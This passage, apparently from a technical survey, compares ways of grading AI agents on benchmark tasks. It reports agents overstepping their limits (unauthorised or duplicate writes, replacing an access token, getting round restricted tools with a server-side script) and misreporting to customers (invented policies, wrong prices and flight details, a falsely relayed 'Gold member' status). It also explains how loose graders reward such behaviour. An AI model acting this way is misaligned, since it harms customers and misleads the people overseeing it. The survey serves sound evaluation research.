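The author also lists fields to ignore, such as `updated_at`, which records when a row last changed. Every change in the diff must either match an assertion or affect only ignored fields. If any change does neither, the task fails, and even the benchmark's graded score, which otherwise gives credit for each satisfied assertion, drops to zero.

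In the example, the third assertion fails because two new tickets match it and the expected count is 1. The edit to Ben's address matches no assertion, so the task would fail even without the duplicate ticket.

How much this rule catches depends on when an assertion counts as explaining a change. Suppose the agent marks order 1001 as returned and also changes its delivery date. If the first assertion explains the entire updated row, the rule misses the date change. To catch it, the rule has to check each changed field separately. New records raise a similar problem, because the third assertion accepts any ticket about order 1001, including one that the agent assigned to the wrong department.

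Pysklo and colleagues had language models write the tasks, including the assertions and the list of ignored fields. Reviewers then checked that each task was possible in the sandbox and made some harder by removing identifiers or adding distracting records. One Box task asks the agent to find two copies of a text file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy, and tag the other if it mentions Argentina. An agent that also changed a neighbouring file would fail, even though the assertions don't have to name that file.

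### Thinkingbox and AppWorld

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a Microsoft benchmark of 507 cases in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal support. It uses whole-database match, comparing a hash of the agent's database with a hash of the correct one. If the hashes differ, the software also reports wrong field values, missing changes and extra changes. For Ana's return, it would list ticket 502 and Ben's address.

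This report doesn't change the score, but it makes the failures easier to study. Li and colleagues analysed 121,680 attempts by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. An attempt could have several kinds of error.

| Found in the failed attempts | Share |
|---|---|
| A field with the wrong value | 77.6% |
| An extra, unintended change | 43.3% |
| A missing change | 25.4% |

The categories overlap, so the 43.3% includes attempts in which the agent made an extra change and also failed to do the job. An agent that books the wrong room, for example, has made an extra booking and failed to make the right one. The figures don't show how many attempts failed only because of an extra change.

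They do show that the conversation is a poor guide to whether the task succeeded. In 80.9% of the failed attempts, the agent had made at least one write action and ended with an apparently complete reply. In 67.2%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error, so anyone judging by these signs would have counted those attempts as successes.

Thinkingbox accepts any sequence of actions that leads to the correct final database, but each case has only one. Li and colleagues therefore left out cases with several defensible outcomes, which makes the strict check fairer but excludes a common kind of office work. The databases are small, with 72 to 231 rows per domain, so an agent has fewer unrelated records to damage than it would in a real company.

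The benchmark is still difficult. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of attempts, and its estimated chance of passing the same case 20 times in a row averaged 47.5%. The strict check can also provide a usable training signal. Reinforcement learning with rewards from Thinkingbox raised the score of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 51.7% to 60.8%.

In *AppWorld* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, agents write code to operate a simulated world of apps and people. According to Li and colleagues, its tests of the final state accept alternative solutions while detecting collateral changes, meaning changes to things the task didn't involve. An AppWorld task can therefore have several correct end states, unlike a Thinkingbox case, but someone has to work out which differences are acceptable for each task.

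### An audit of checks that looked only for the requested state

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested agents on 729 tasks on the business platforms ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. Their success checks, which they call validators, test whether the requested state exists and ignore any other change. To find out what the validators had missed, they examined every request to change data in the recorded runs.

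The audit covered 5,825 runs by two kinds of agent, each tested with four models. The terminal agent writes commands that call a platform's programming interface directly, while the tool-use agent chooses from a fixed set of tools.

| | Terminal agent | Tool-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs audited | 2,911 | 2,914 |
| Runs with at least one request to change data | 73.0% | 47.4% |
| Such requests per run | 3.30 | 1.23 |
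| Requests the platform refused | 31% | 2% |
| Duplicates, when the task asked for one new record | 2 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Unrequested writes, when the task asked only for information | 9 of 465 | 2 of 466 |

An agent asked to create one problem record created two, PRB0040003 and PRB0040004, but the run still counted as a success because the validator looked for a matching record and found one. The clearest case of an unrequested write came from a GitLab task that asked the agent to read the access token for a news feed. Three of the four models tried to replace the token instead, which would cut off any program still using the old one.

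Bechard and colleagues conclude that unintended writes are rare for both agents, but they counted them in only about 1,330 runs, less than a quarter of the total. They counted duplicates only in tasks that asked for one new ServiceNow record, and unrequested writes only in tasks that asked for information. In the other runs, the agent was supposed to change something, and they did not count how often it also changed something else. Their count would therefore exclude an agent that made the right refund but also edited Ben's address.

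The tool-use agent created no duplicates, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems. It had no tool for creating hardware assets or problem records, two of the five kinds of record these tasks asked for. For the other three, its tools often limited which fields it could set. It succeeded in only 2% of the 200 runs, compared with 89% for the terminal agent.

Auditing requests has further limits, because a request and its reply don't show what the database finally contained:

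- A request can appear to succeed and do nothing. When the terminal agent asked ServiceNow to let it act as another user, the platform returned a success code, but the switch never took effect.
- One request can cause many changes. In 12 ServiceNow tasks, the tool-use agent got around its limited tools by creating a script that runs on the server. The log records the creation of the script, but the script itself can change any data the agent's account has access to.
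- A platform's own rules can pass a change on to other records, and the agent never sends a request for those later changes.
- Some agents leave no readable requests. The experiment also included an agent that used a web browser, but a click that submits a form looks the same in its log as a click that opens a menu, so the audit had to leave it out.

Comparing every table in the database before and after each run would avoid all four problems. Bechard and colleagues recommend also checking that the agent made no unrequested changes. They cite AppWorld and the negative assertions in *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), whose tasks involve sales, support and other office software. A negative assertion names something that must not be in the end state. It is easy to add to an existing check, but unlike a closed-world rule, it catches only the mistakes its author anticipated.

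### Judging every write

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the agent's individual writes, instead of the net change, with a list of what the user authorised. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each successful write, a program records the tool, the action, the target, the fields that changed, and whether the effect reached anyone outside the organisation. It then computes

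unauthorised writes = W − (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

where W is the set of writes the agent made, A_explicit is the set the user authorised, and A_implicit is a small set of bookkeeping writes that follow from the authorised ones. A separate test replays the writes and checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

The tasks contain traps. In one, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent may be tempted to comment on a linked internal ticket too. In another, a user asks it to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, so the authorised set is empty and forwarding either email is a violation. An end-state check could pass an agent that guessed correctly.

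Eleven models attempted each task once, for 2,211 runs in total. They made unauthorised writes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that met the goal. The 12.8% figure overstates how often agents complete a task correctly but also make unauthorised writes, because ambiguous tasks have no goal to meet and automatically count as successes. Without those tasks, the figure is 4.1%. The models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks.

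These rates come from tasks designed to provoke overstepping, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary work. They are more useful for comparing models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%, a difference that checking only the goal would miss. Overstepping was also about twice as common for targets that belonged to a thread or series, or had related records in another tool, as for targets that stood alone or only had outside recipients nearby.

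The formula compares sets, which don't record how often something occurs. As written, it would treat two replies to the right email as a single authorised write, so it wouldn't detect a customer getting the same message twice. Agent-Diff's expected counts solve this problem for database records.

### Changes that are hard to classify

Some changes are hard to classify as "called for" or "not called for", and checking the net diff can give a different answer from checking each write.

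| Case | Closed-world diff check | Check of every write |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an email marks it as read | Fails unless the field is ignored | Passes if opening an email counts as reading |
| The agent repeats a call that sets the same value | Passes | Passes |
| The agent adds an unrequested but useful note | Fails | Fails |
| The agent cancels the wrong order, then restores it exactly | Passes | Fails |
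| The agent tells a customer someone else's address | Passes | Passes |

Logs and read markers cause problems because they make a lookup change the database. Suppose an agent opens three emails to find Ana's order number, then issues her refund. The reference actions contain only the refund, so all three emails are still unread in s*, and the agent fails a whole-database comparison because it opened them. In training, this would reward agents that guess the order number instead of looking it up. Developers can exclude the read marker from the comparison, but they need to check it when a user asks the agent to mark an email as unread. The ignored fields therefore have to vary by task, as they do in Agent-Diff.

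Whether a helpful note should count as a violation depends on policy. In SABench, commenting on the internal ticket about an outage is a violation, although many support teams would want the ticket to mention the customer's email. *Task Success Is Not Enough* acknowledges this difficulty and measures only whether a write stayed within the task's stated permission, not how much harm it did. The answer key can follow the agent's written policy if that policy covers when to add notes. Otherwise, the answer key enforces the task author's preference, which the agent has no way of knowing.

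A change that the agent later undoes does not appear in the diff, as with the hotel amenity in *StateForge*'s Amsterdam task. The temporary change usually does no harm in a mock service because nobody else is using the database, but at a real airline another passenger could buy the seat between a mistaken cancellation and its reversal.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) labels each data-changing tool in its simulated environment as either a write, which the agent can correct later, or destructive, which it can't. Another label states whether calling the tool twice with the same arguments has the same effect as calling it once, which is true of setting an address but not of opening a ticket. A checker could use these labels to allow mistakes that the agent corrected, penalise any unauthorised destructive call, and distinguish a safe retry from one that creates a duplicate.

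Other harm happens outside the database. A mock service can store sent emails in a table, so that an unwanted message appears in the diff as a new record. If it doesn't, an agent could move a meeting and email invitations to people at other companies, and the diff may show only the new start time. About half of the SABench runs with unauthorised writes had effects visible outside the organisation, and deleting the record of an email doesn't recall the email.

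An agent can disclose private data to the customer without changing any record, and a state check can't detect that. Thinkingbox also tests the agent's final reply in 30 of its cases, for example to check that it doesn't reveal a hotel's confidential classification. The other 477 cases are graded on the database alone.

### Ignoring some changes without hiding harm

A strict rule catches damage that nobody anticipated, but it also fails agents for differences that don't matter. A loose rule fails fewer agents for such differences but can miss the damage. The usual compromise is to keep the closed-world rule and add an allow-list of fields where differences don't count, typically timestamps and automatically generated identifiers. With this allow-list, the refund in the five-table shop that failed because its random number differed from the one in the replay would pass.

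Each entry on the list also creates a place where a real error can hide. Three choices for the shop show how the risk varies:

| Ignored field | Harmless variation it accepts | Error it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Time of last update | The agent finishes a minute later | Almost none |
| Refund number | The tool draws a different number | Another record points to the wrong refund |
| Ticket text | The agent words the ticket differently | The agent copies Ana's card number into the ticket |

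The third entry is too broad. It would be safer to restrict the text, for example by requiring it to mention order 1001 and contain no card number. Agent-Diff's assertions can require a field to contain specific text, so they can check for the order number. The developer would have to write a separate test for the card number.

The records an allow-list entry covers matter as much as the field it names. Ignoring the text of the new ticket about order 1001 lets the agent word that ticket freely, but ignoring ticket text throughout the database would also let it overwrite the notes on every existing ticket undetected. An allow-list is therefore safest when it applies to particular records in a particular task, although this means more work for the author and more chances to forget a harmless field.

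Developers can test an allow-list before using it. They can take a correct end state, make some changes that should pass and others that should fail, and run the check on each version. For Ana's return, a reworded ticket should pass, while a second ticket, a new address for Ben and an overwritten note on an old ticket should each fail.

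## Judging the sequence of actions instead of the outcome

A state check ignores how the agent reached the end state. Trajectory matching instead compares the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence or a list of required steps. This can catch misconduct that leaves the database unchanged, but a strict version also fails agents that did the job in an unexpected way.

A small task makes the methods easy to compare. In the five-table shop, Ana gives her order number, asks to return the order, and asks for a new address on her account. The reference solution has two write actions:

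1. `return_order(1001)`
2. `change_address("Ana", "9 Oak Road")`

Neither action affects the other, so the reverse sequence is just as good. An agent may also look up the order first, which changes nothing.

### From exact sequences to required events

The strictest method requires exactly the reference calls in the same sequence. It fails an agent that changes the address first or one that looks up the order before returning it. A looser method requires the same set of calls in any sequence, so it passes the first agent but still fails the second. Either method can compare whole calls or only tool names. If it compares only names, it passes an agent that changes Ben's address instead of Ana's.

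Sierra's τ²-bench offers a looser criterion called action matching, which tests whether every reference action appears somewhere in the conversation. Extra calls don't matter, so the reversal and the lookup both pass. An agent that also changes Ben's address passes unless the task has another criterion, such as a database match.

*Gaia2* compares only write actions, and agents can read as much as they like. Its verifier works in four steps:

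1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool. The counts must equal those in the reference.
2. It looks for an agent action to match each reference action. Identifiers must be identical, while a judge model decides whether free text, such as the body of an email, is equivalent.
3. It checks the order. The reference is a graph that links each action to those it depends on, and the agent must have carried out those earlier actions first.
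4. If the task specifies a time, the action must come no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

Ana's two requests would have no link between them, so either order would pass. If the shop posted a return label to the address on file, the author would add a link, and the agent would have to change the address first.

*Gaia2* tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled runs. It agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. A judge model that received all the actions and criteria at once agreed 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct. The labels recorded the verdict that the verifier was supposed to give, so the test measures how accurately it applies its rules and not whether those rules are fair. Under one rule, no two write actions count as equivalent, so an agent that sends the right message through the Chats app fails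 if the reference used the Messages app.

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, take a different approach in a benchmark from Apple. They list milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. In one task, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. The task has four milestones:

1. The settings database shows that mobile service is on.
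2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls the tool for sending messages with the correct arguments, after the first two milestones.
4. The message database contains a message with the exact phone number and approximately the right text, after the third.

The first and last milestones check the database, and the other two check tool calls. A program scores the similarity between each milestone and each turn of the conversation on a scale from 0 to 1. It then assigns milestones to turns, keeping the required order, so that the average similarity is as high as possible. An incomplete run can therefore earn partial credit.

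The program scores minefields in the same way and combines the two results:

score = milestone score × (1 if the minefield score is 0, otherwise 0)

A single forbidden event therefore reduces the score to zero. Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for tasks that the agent can't complete because a necessary tool is missing. In one such task, the agent needs the current time but has no way to find it. GPT-4 made up a time and passed it to a tool that calculates the difference between two times. A state check would have missed this because the calculation changed no records.

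Milestones allow many routes, but only those their author thought of. If the agent found the phone number in an old message instead of the contacts, it would miss the second milestone. Milestones also take a lot of work to write. Two experts prepared the 1,032 test scenarios. One wrote them, and the other played the agent to check the milestones and minefields. The benchmark has only 34 tools, partly to keep this work manageable.

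*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025) combines a state check with required calls in its multi-turn test. The user's messages are fixed in advance, and each has a set of expected calls. The state check runs at the end of each turn, according to *bfcl v3*, EvalScope's guide to running the test. A second check looks for missing calls in the agent's responses. If either check fails, the whole conversation scores 0. The second check is necessary because in some turns the user only asks for information, and an agent that did nothing would pass the state check.

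The table applies each method to four versions of Ana's task and includes whole-database match for comparison. In the last version, the agent enters the wrong address for Ana and then corrects it within the same turn.

| Method | Reverse order | Extra lookup | Ben's address also changed | Wrong address, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Same set of calls | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
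| Required calls present | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Matched write actions (*Gaia2*) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Milestones and minefields (ToolSandbox) | Pass | Pass | Pass unless forbidden | Pass unless forbidden |
| State check and required calls (BFCL) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Whole-database match | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Whole-database match gives sensible results for the first three versions. The methods that inspect actions do better only if the corrected mistake should count against the agent, or if the agent did something wrong that the database doesn't show.

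### The case for scoring outcomes

Most tasks have more good solutions than their author can list. Five unrelated requests can be handled in 120 orders, even before counting alternative tools or lookups. In a correction to one τ-bench airline task, *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists three valid orders for changing a reservation's flights, passenger and bags. An end-state comparison accepts all three without a list, as long as they produce the same database.

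Anthropic advises against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. Its engineers found this "too rigid", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers hadn't anticipated. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for coding agents on complex tasks, although one alternative it suggests is a judge model that assesses whether the agent's steps were safe and effective.

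Strict matching is particularly harmful in training because it can penalise an agent for gathering information. Suppose all eight rollouts of Ana's task end correctly, but six of them looked up the order first. If the reward requires an exact match with the two reference calls, only the other two rollouts receive it. Their advantage is √(6/2) ≈ +1.73, while the six that looked up the order get −√(2/6) ≈ −0.58, so the model learns to issue refunds without looking at the order.

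Trial and error also makes a fixed sequence unsuitable. In the text-message task, the agent may discover that mobile service is off only when its first attempt to send the message fails. The failed attempt is a reasonable way to find out, but it adds a call that a minimal reference sequence wouldn't contain.

τ-bench never compares its reference actions with the agent's own calls, so Lu and colleagues are mistaken when they criticise it for requiring agents to follow a single predetermined sequence.

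### The case for scoring actions

An agent can break a procedural rule and still leave the database in the correct state, as in the return issued without the customer's confirmation. Similarly, skipping a required identity check does no damage when the customer is genuine, but the next caller might be an impostor. A state check would reward this risky habit in every training task where the customer is genuine.

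An agent can also read another customer's records without changing the final database. Mistakes that the agent corrects don't show up there either, which is one reason *Gaia2* checks every write. Its verifier can distinguish an agent that puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then fixes it from one that gets it right the first time. *Gaia2* also reports that sequences of write actions are easier for people to read and annotate than differences between databases.

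State checks are weakest when the agent should refuse a request, because the correct end state is then the same as the initial state, and an agent that changes nothing passes whatever else it does. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes such a case from τ-bench's airline domain. A customer named Mei Brown complained about a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". The task required only the lookup and an unchanged database, so the agent received the full reward. The colleague might well have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

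A list of required calls wouldn't have caught this error either, because the agent made both the lookup and the transfer. The false statement was in the text the agent sent with the transfer, so the check would have had to compare that text with the customer's profile.

Developers can require a few essential steps without prescribing the rest. Anthropic illustrates this with a refund task. A state check confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and a separate check requires calls that verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. The agent can make any other calls it needs. As written, the example doesn't require the identity check to come before the refund.

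Procedural rules can also take less work to write than reference sequences. The developer writes a rule like "Verify the customer before any write action" once for every task in the shop, but has to write a new reference sequence for each task.

### Rule violations in fully rewarded runs

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) measured how often agents break rules while still receiving the maximum score. Their program, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. For one airline conversation, it extracted 68 rules about responses and 36 about the order of steps. It also predicts which tool calls the task should need. Judge models then compare the conversation with the rules and the prediction, which costs about two cents per run.

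The researchers examined 424 runs of τ²-bench by three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect reward in 58 runs, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them, or 83%.

This figure is a poor measure of harm, because many of the violations were breaches of format. The agent's instructions forbid it to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude did this 449 times, making up most of the 723 violations found across its successful and failed runs. It also did arithmetic itself 11 times when it should have used the calculator tool. In the example Sharma and colleagues quote, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507.

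AgentPex also flags departures from the plan it predicted. In one successful run, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to cancel two that conflicted with others, and the agent cancelled the right two. AgentPex lowered the agent's score partly for telling the customer that the itinerary "now makes more sense", which breaks a rule against subjective comments. It also flagged the agent for not looking up the reservations again afterwards. The predicted plan included that check, which would be useful if tools could fail silently, but the customer hadn't asked for it.

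The rate would probably differ for other models. GPT-4.1 combined a message with a tool call only 29 times, and o4-mini never did. But in seven instances o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity, which is a more serious fault. Counting all violations equally would make Claude's formatting habit look far worse than these unverified changes.

Sharma and colleagues checked 13 reported violations by hand and found no false alarms. All 13 came from the telecom domain and from one of the program's seven evaluators, so the check was narrow. They also tested whether that evaluator's scores predicted the outcome. Given one successful and one failed run, it would score the failed run lower about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the conversation for broken rules is therefore a poor substitute for checking the database.

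Cao and colleagues, at the travel technology company Amadeus, examined more consequential violations in March 2026. They define a corrupt success as a run that reaches the correct end state but violates procedure along the way. To count as a clean success, a run must earn the benchmark's reward and pass six gates, each scored 0 or 1:

clean success = reward × g₁ × g₂ × g₃ × g₄ × g₅ × g₆

| Gate | What the agent must do | Violation found in a rewarded run |
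|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Follow the rules | Offered a $100 certificate to an ineligible customer |
| Policy faithfulness | Describe the rules accurately | Invented a 48-hour period for free cancellation |
| Execution consistency | Do what it says it does | Never made a transfer that the customer had agreed to |
| Data faithfulness | Report data accurately | Quoted a total of $282 when the tools' prices implied $542 |
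| Intent adherence | Respect the customer's wishes | Offered a transfer after the customer had refused one |
| Question fulfilment | Answer direct questions | Transferred the customer without answering a question |

GPT-5 judged every run on all six gates. Each of the three tested models attempted each τ-bench task four times.

| Model | Domain | Rewarded runs | Clean successes | Corrupt share of rewarded runs |
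|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The gates changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral had more rewarded runs than Kimi but fewer clean successes. They also made the agents look much less consistent. GPT-5 earned the reward in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but succeeded cleanly in all four on only 24%.

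An agent can mishandle a request and still leave the database correct, as happened in one of Kimi's rewarded runs. A customer moved to a cheaper flight and asked for the refund as a certificate. The tool rejected the certificate, so the agent sent the $2,580 to the customer's gift card without asking. The reference solution used the same gift card, so the database matched. The agent had also told the customer that one of the flights left at 5 p.m., when it left at 11 p.m.

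To test the judge, Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of its verdicts, depending on the model. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but this check doesn't show how many violations it missed. The check also doesn't rule out that GPT-5 was more lenient towards its own runs than towards those of the other two models.

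Even a real violation isn't always the agent's fault. In one airline run, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket and offered a new booking for $186. The simulated customer accepted but put the stop marker in the same message, so the conversation ended before the agent could make the booking. The judge recorded a broken promise. The benchmark gave full reward because the database was unchanged, and would have given 0 if the agent had made the booking the customer wanted. The agent was at fault for one other violation in this run, when it tried to transfer the customer against her explicit wishes.

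The gates also treat every violation as equally bad. A run fails whether the agent misstates a refund or says that basic economy tickets can't be changed without mentioning the exception for cabin upgrades. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk. Weighting would matter even more in training, because if every rollout in a group breaks the same trivial rule, a strict gate gives them all 0 and the model learns nothing about the task.

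The results only partly support trajectory matching, because many of the violations were in what the agents said. A program that compares tool calls would miss an invented cancellation rule or a wrong departure time. In the airline runs, false statements about policy or data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. Policy compliance violations accounted for 24–35%, and some of those were improper offers that the agent never carried out. This pattern is expected because the study counts only runs that earned the reward, and a forbidden write that permanently changed the database would usually have prevented the agent from earning it.

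### Whether write actions decide success

If trajectory matching is to ignore some calls, as *Gaia2* does, it helps to know which calls matter. Cuadron and colleagues, at Amazon, studied this with a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how different factors change the odds of an outcome. They counted the write actions and other actions in each τ-bench run and compared the counts with those in a successful reference run. The model has the form

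log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × d_write + b₂ × d_other

where p is the chance of success, d_write is the difference in the number of write actions, and d_other is the difference in the number of other actions. The differences have no sign, so one action too many counts the same as one too few. The table shows how much each additional difference reduced the odds of success.

| Model | Domain | Write actions | Other actions |
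|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 65% | 1%* |
| | Airline | 87% | 4%* |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 55% | 2%* |
| | Airline | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 92% | 9% |
| | Airline | 96% | 19% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

The reduction for write actions was therefore 55–92% in retail and 87–96% in airline. The paper's abstract swaps the two domains. These are reductions in the odds of success, not in the success rate. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. A 96% cut reduces the odds to 0.12 to 1, a success rate of about 11%, while a 55% cut leaves a success rate of about 57%.

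The way τ-bench computes its score largely explains why Cuadron and colleagues conclude that failures come mainly from errors in write actions. An unnecessary write usually makes the database differ from the reference, which an unnecessary lookup never does. Their regression would therefore find a strong effect of writes even if the lookups mattered a great deal to the customer, for example because they exposed private data.

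A different number of writes doesn't always lead to failure. An agent that enters a wrong address for Ana and then corrects it makes three writes instead of two and still earns the reward. If every difference led to failure, the estimated reduction in the odds of success would approach 100%. The smaller reductions in retail suggest that more of the differences in that domain were harmless, although the regression doesn't show why.

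The count is also a crude measure of error. Suppose Ana asks only for a refund, so the reference has one write action. An agent that refunds the wrong order also makes one, so its difference is zero despite a serious mistake. An agent that wrongly refuses makes none, so the regression counts a deviation of one write action, though the agent never took a risky action.

Lookups may also matter more than the table suggests. If an agent never reads Ana's order, it may fail to issue the refund, and the run is then missing both a lookup and a write. Because the regression holds the number of writes constant when estimating the effect of lookups, it attributes most of this failure to the missing write.

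An experiment by Cuadron and colleagues provides better evidence. They added safeguards before write actions, which made up only 14–18% of steps. One safeguard asked the simulated customer to confirm each write, and the other reminded the agent of the relevant rules. They tested Qwen3-Thinking on corrected versions of the tasks. Each condition with a safeguard also used a system that shortened the conversation history.

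| Domain | No safeguards | Rule reminders | Customer confirmation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 58.0% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.7% |
| Retail | 66.9% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 77.7% |

Extra care before write actions therefore seems to help, although the shorter history may explain part of the gain. Stronger models benefited less. On the corrected retail tasks, GPT-5 rose from 81.4% to 83.0% with the full system, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 82.3% to 81.0%.

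The experiment still doesn't show that writes deserve more attention than lookups, because no condition applied the same safeguards before lookups. Its success measure also depends on the final database. To separate the importance of writes from the design of the score, people would have to judge whether each customer was served properly, including whether the agent followed procedure and told the truth. The regression would then have to predict those judgments instead of the reward.

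## Checking what the agent told the user

Many customers want an answer rather than a change to their records. Ana might ask how much she paid for her kettle and mugs. An agent that answers $56, one that answers $65 and one that never replies all leave the database unchanged, so a state check passes all three.

Refusals have the same problem. If Ana asks on 10 June to return the order, 37 days after delivery, the agent should refuse because the 30-day window has closed. If it instead tells her that the shop never takes back kettles, the database is still correct, but Ana misunderstands the rules.

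These tasks need a check on what the agent told the user. Developers can search the agent's messages for required strings, have the agent submit its answer in a fixed format, or use a judge model to decide whether a written statement about the conversation is true.

### Strings, values and assertions

τ-bench's search for required strings costs almost nothing and always gives the same verdict on the same conversation. It works better for figures than for reasons. A key for the June refusal might require "30", but that string also appears in "your refund will take 30 days".

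With a structured answer, the agent fills in a named field, such as `{"amount_paid": 56.00}`, and the program compares numbers instead of characters. Eligibility can be a true-or-false field, and the reason for a refusal can be a choice from a list. But the customer never reads the field, so an agent could enter 56 and tell Ana $65. This method therefore suits questions from another program better than conversations.

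A natural-language assertion is a statement that a judge model checks against the conversation. Sierra's example for τ²-bench is "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". EvalScope's *tau2 bench*, a guide to running the benchmark, reproduces an airline task in which a customer wants to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. If the agent refuses, the customer claims that a support representative has already approved the cancellation. The reference solution contains only two lookups and the list of required strings is empty, so grading the conversation depends on assertions. A correct refusal can then pass in any wording, provided the judge model is reliable.

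Adding assertions doesn't help if another check contradicts them. In the airline run where the customer accepted a new $186 booking, the assertions only checked that the agent didn't cancel or change her existing reservation. Cao and colleagues point out that the new booking would have satisfied these assertions but still failed the whole-database match.

Some correct answers are created only during the episode, such as a reference number that a tool draws at random. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a report on a voice model, describes a training environment that checks assertions against the episode's own database, dialogue and tool calls. For example, after placing a hold, the agent has to tell the customer the hold's true reference and expiry.

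### Hard cases for substring matching

Suppose a customer asks what several flights cost altogether. The correct total is $1,628, and the answer key requires "1628". The table shows the results of searching the messages for that string, first as written and then with commas deleted.

| What the agent writes | Correct? | Plain search | Commas deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The total is $1,628." | Yes | Fail | Pass |
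| "The total is $16,280." | No | Fail | Pass |
| "You'll get a refund of $1628." | No | Pass | Pass |
| "It's $1322, $1628 or $1934." | No | Pass | Pass |
| "The total is $1628", and later "Sorry, it's $1528." | No | Pass | Pass |

Deleting commas lets the search match the correct answer, but it also turns $16,280 into 16280, which falsely matches because it contains 1628. A program that extracts each complete number and compares its value gets both rows right. The other three messages contain the exact figure, so no search for it can reject them.

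Searching only the agent's last message would catch the later contradiction, but it would also fail an agent that gave the right total early and ended by wishing the customer a good trip.

A structured answer handles the list and the contradiction better, because the field holds one value and the program can use the last value submitted. An assertion could cover all five rows: "The agent told the customer that the flights cost $1,628 and did not contradict this later."

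In training, these errors affect how the model writes. Suppose all eight rollouts give the correct total, but a plain search accepts only the three that leave out the comma. Those three get an advantage of +1.29 and the others get −0.77, so the model learns to write large numbers without commas. That habit is harmless, but the same check also rewards a harmful one, which is reciting every possible figure.

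### The missing "1628"

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared τ²-bench's verdicts with those of experts who read the complete runs. One task required the answer "1628", which was wrong. In this task, a customer wanted to cancel reservations XEHM4B and 59XX6W and asked what the other upcoming flights cost in total.

| Remaining reservation | Cost |
|---|---|
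| 7WPL39 | $402 |
| 3EMQJ6 | $306 |
| Total | $708 |

The agent told the customer the total was $708. It then carried out an upgrade and the cancellations, and repeated the total in its final message. The database matched the reference end state, and the agent's actions matched all five expected ones. The run still failed because the answer didn't contain "1628". The agent's total was correct, and the expected figure wrongly included reservations that the customer had asked to cancel. The experts passed the run, which was one of 11 disagreements between them and the benchmark in 112 tasks.

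Vaghasiya and colleagues list the case in their retail audit, but it must be an airline task because the airline domain is the only one of τ²-bench's three with reservations in its database.

A more tolerant comparison wouldn't have helped. A program comparing values would also reject 708, and so should a judge model whose assertion gives the total as $1,628. In training, this error in the answer key would reward incorrect answers. If seven of eight rollouts gave a total of $708 and one mistakenly included the cancelled flights, the incorrect rollout would get an advantage of +2.65.

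Instead of typing in a figure, the author could have the program compute it from the end state by adding up the customer's upcoming reservations that the agent hadn't cancelled. The author might still write the wrong query, but a reviewer can see in the query which reservations are included, so the mistake is easier to spot than in a bare "1628".

Sierra revised many airline, retail and telecom tasks for its March 2026 release, often in response to outside audits, so the answer key for this task may differ between versions.

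### When the database is right and the customer is misinformed

A search for required strings can reveal that information is missing, but not that the agent also said something false.

In one airline run that Cao and colleagues examined, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent, Mistral-Large-3, charged $209. The run earned full reward because the charge matched the reference end state and the database has no record of the price the customer accepted. In another rewarded run, the same model said that a flight had been cancelled and the customer was insured, although the tool results showed that the flight had landed and there was no insurance.

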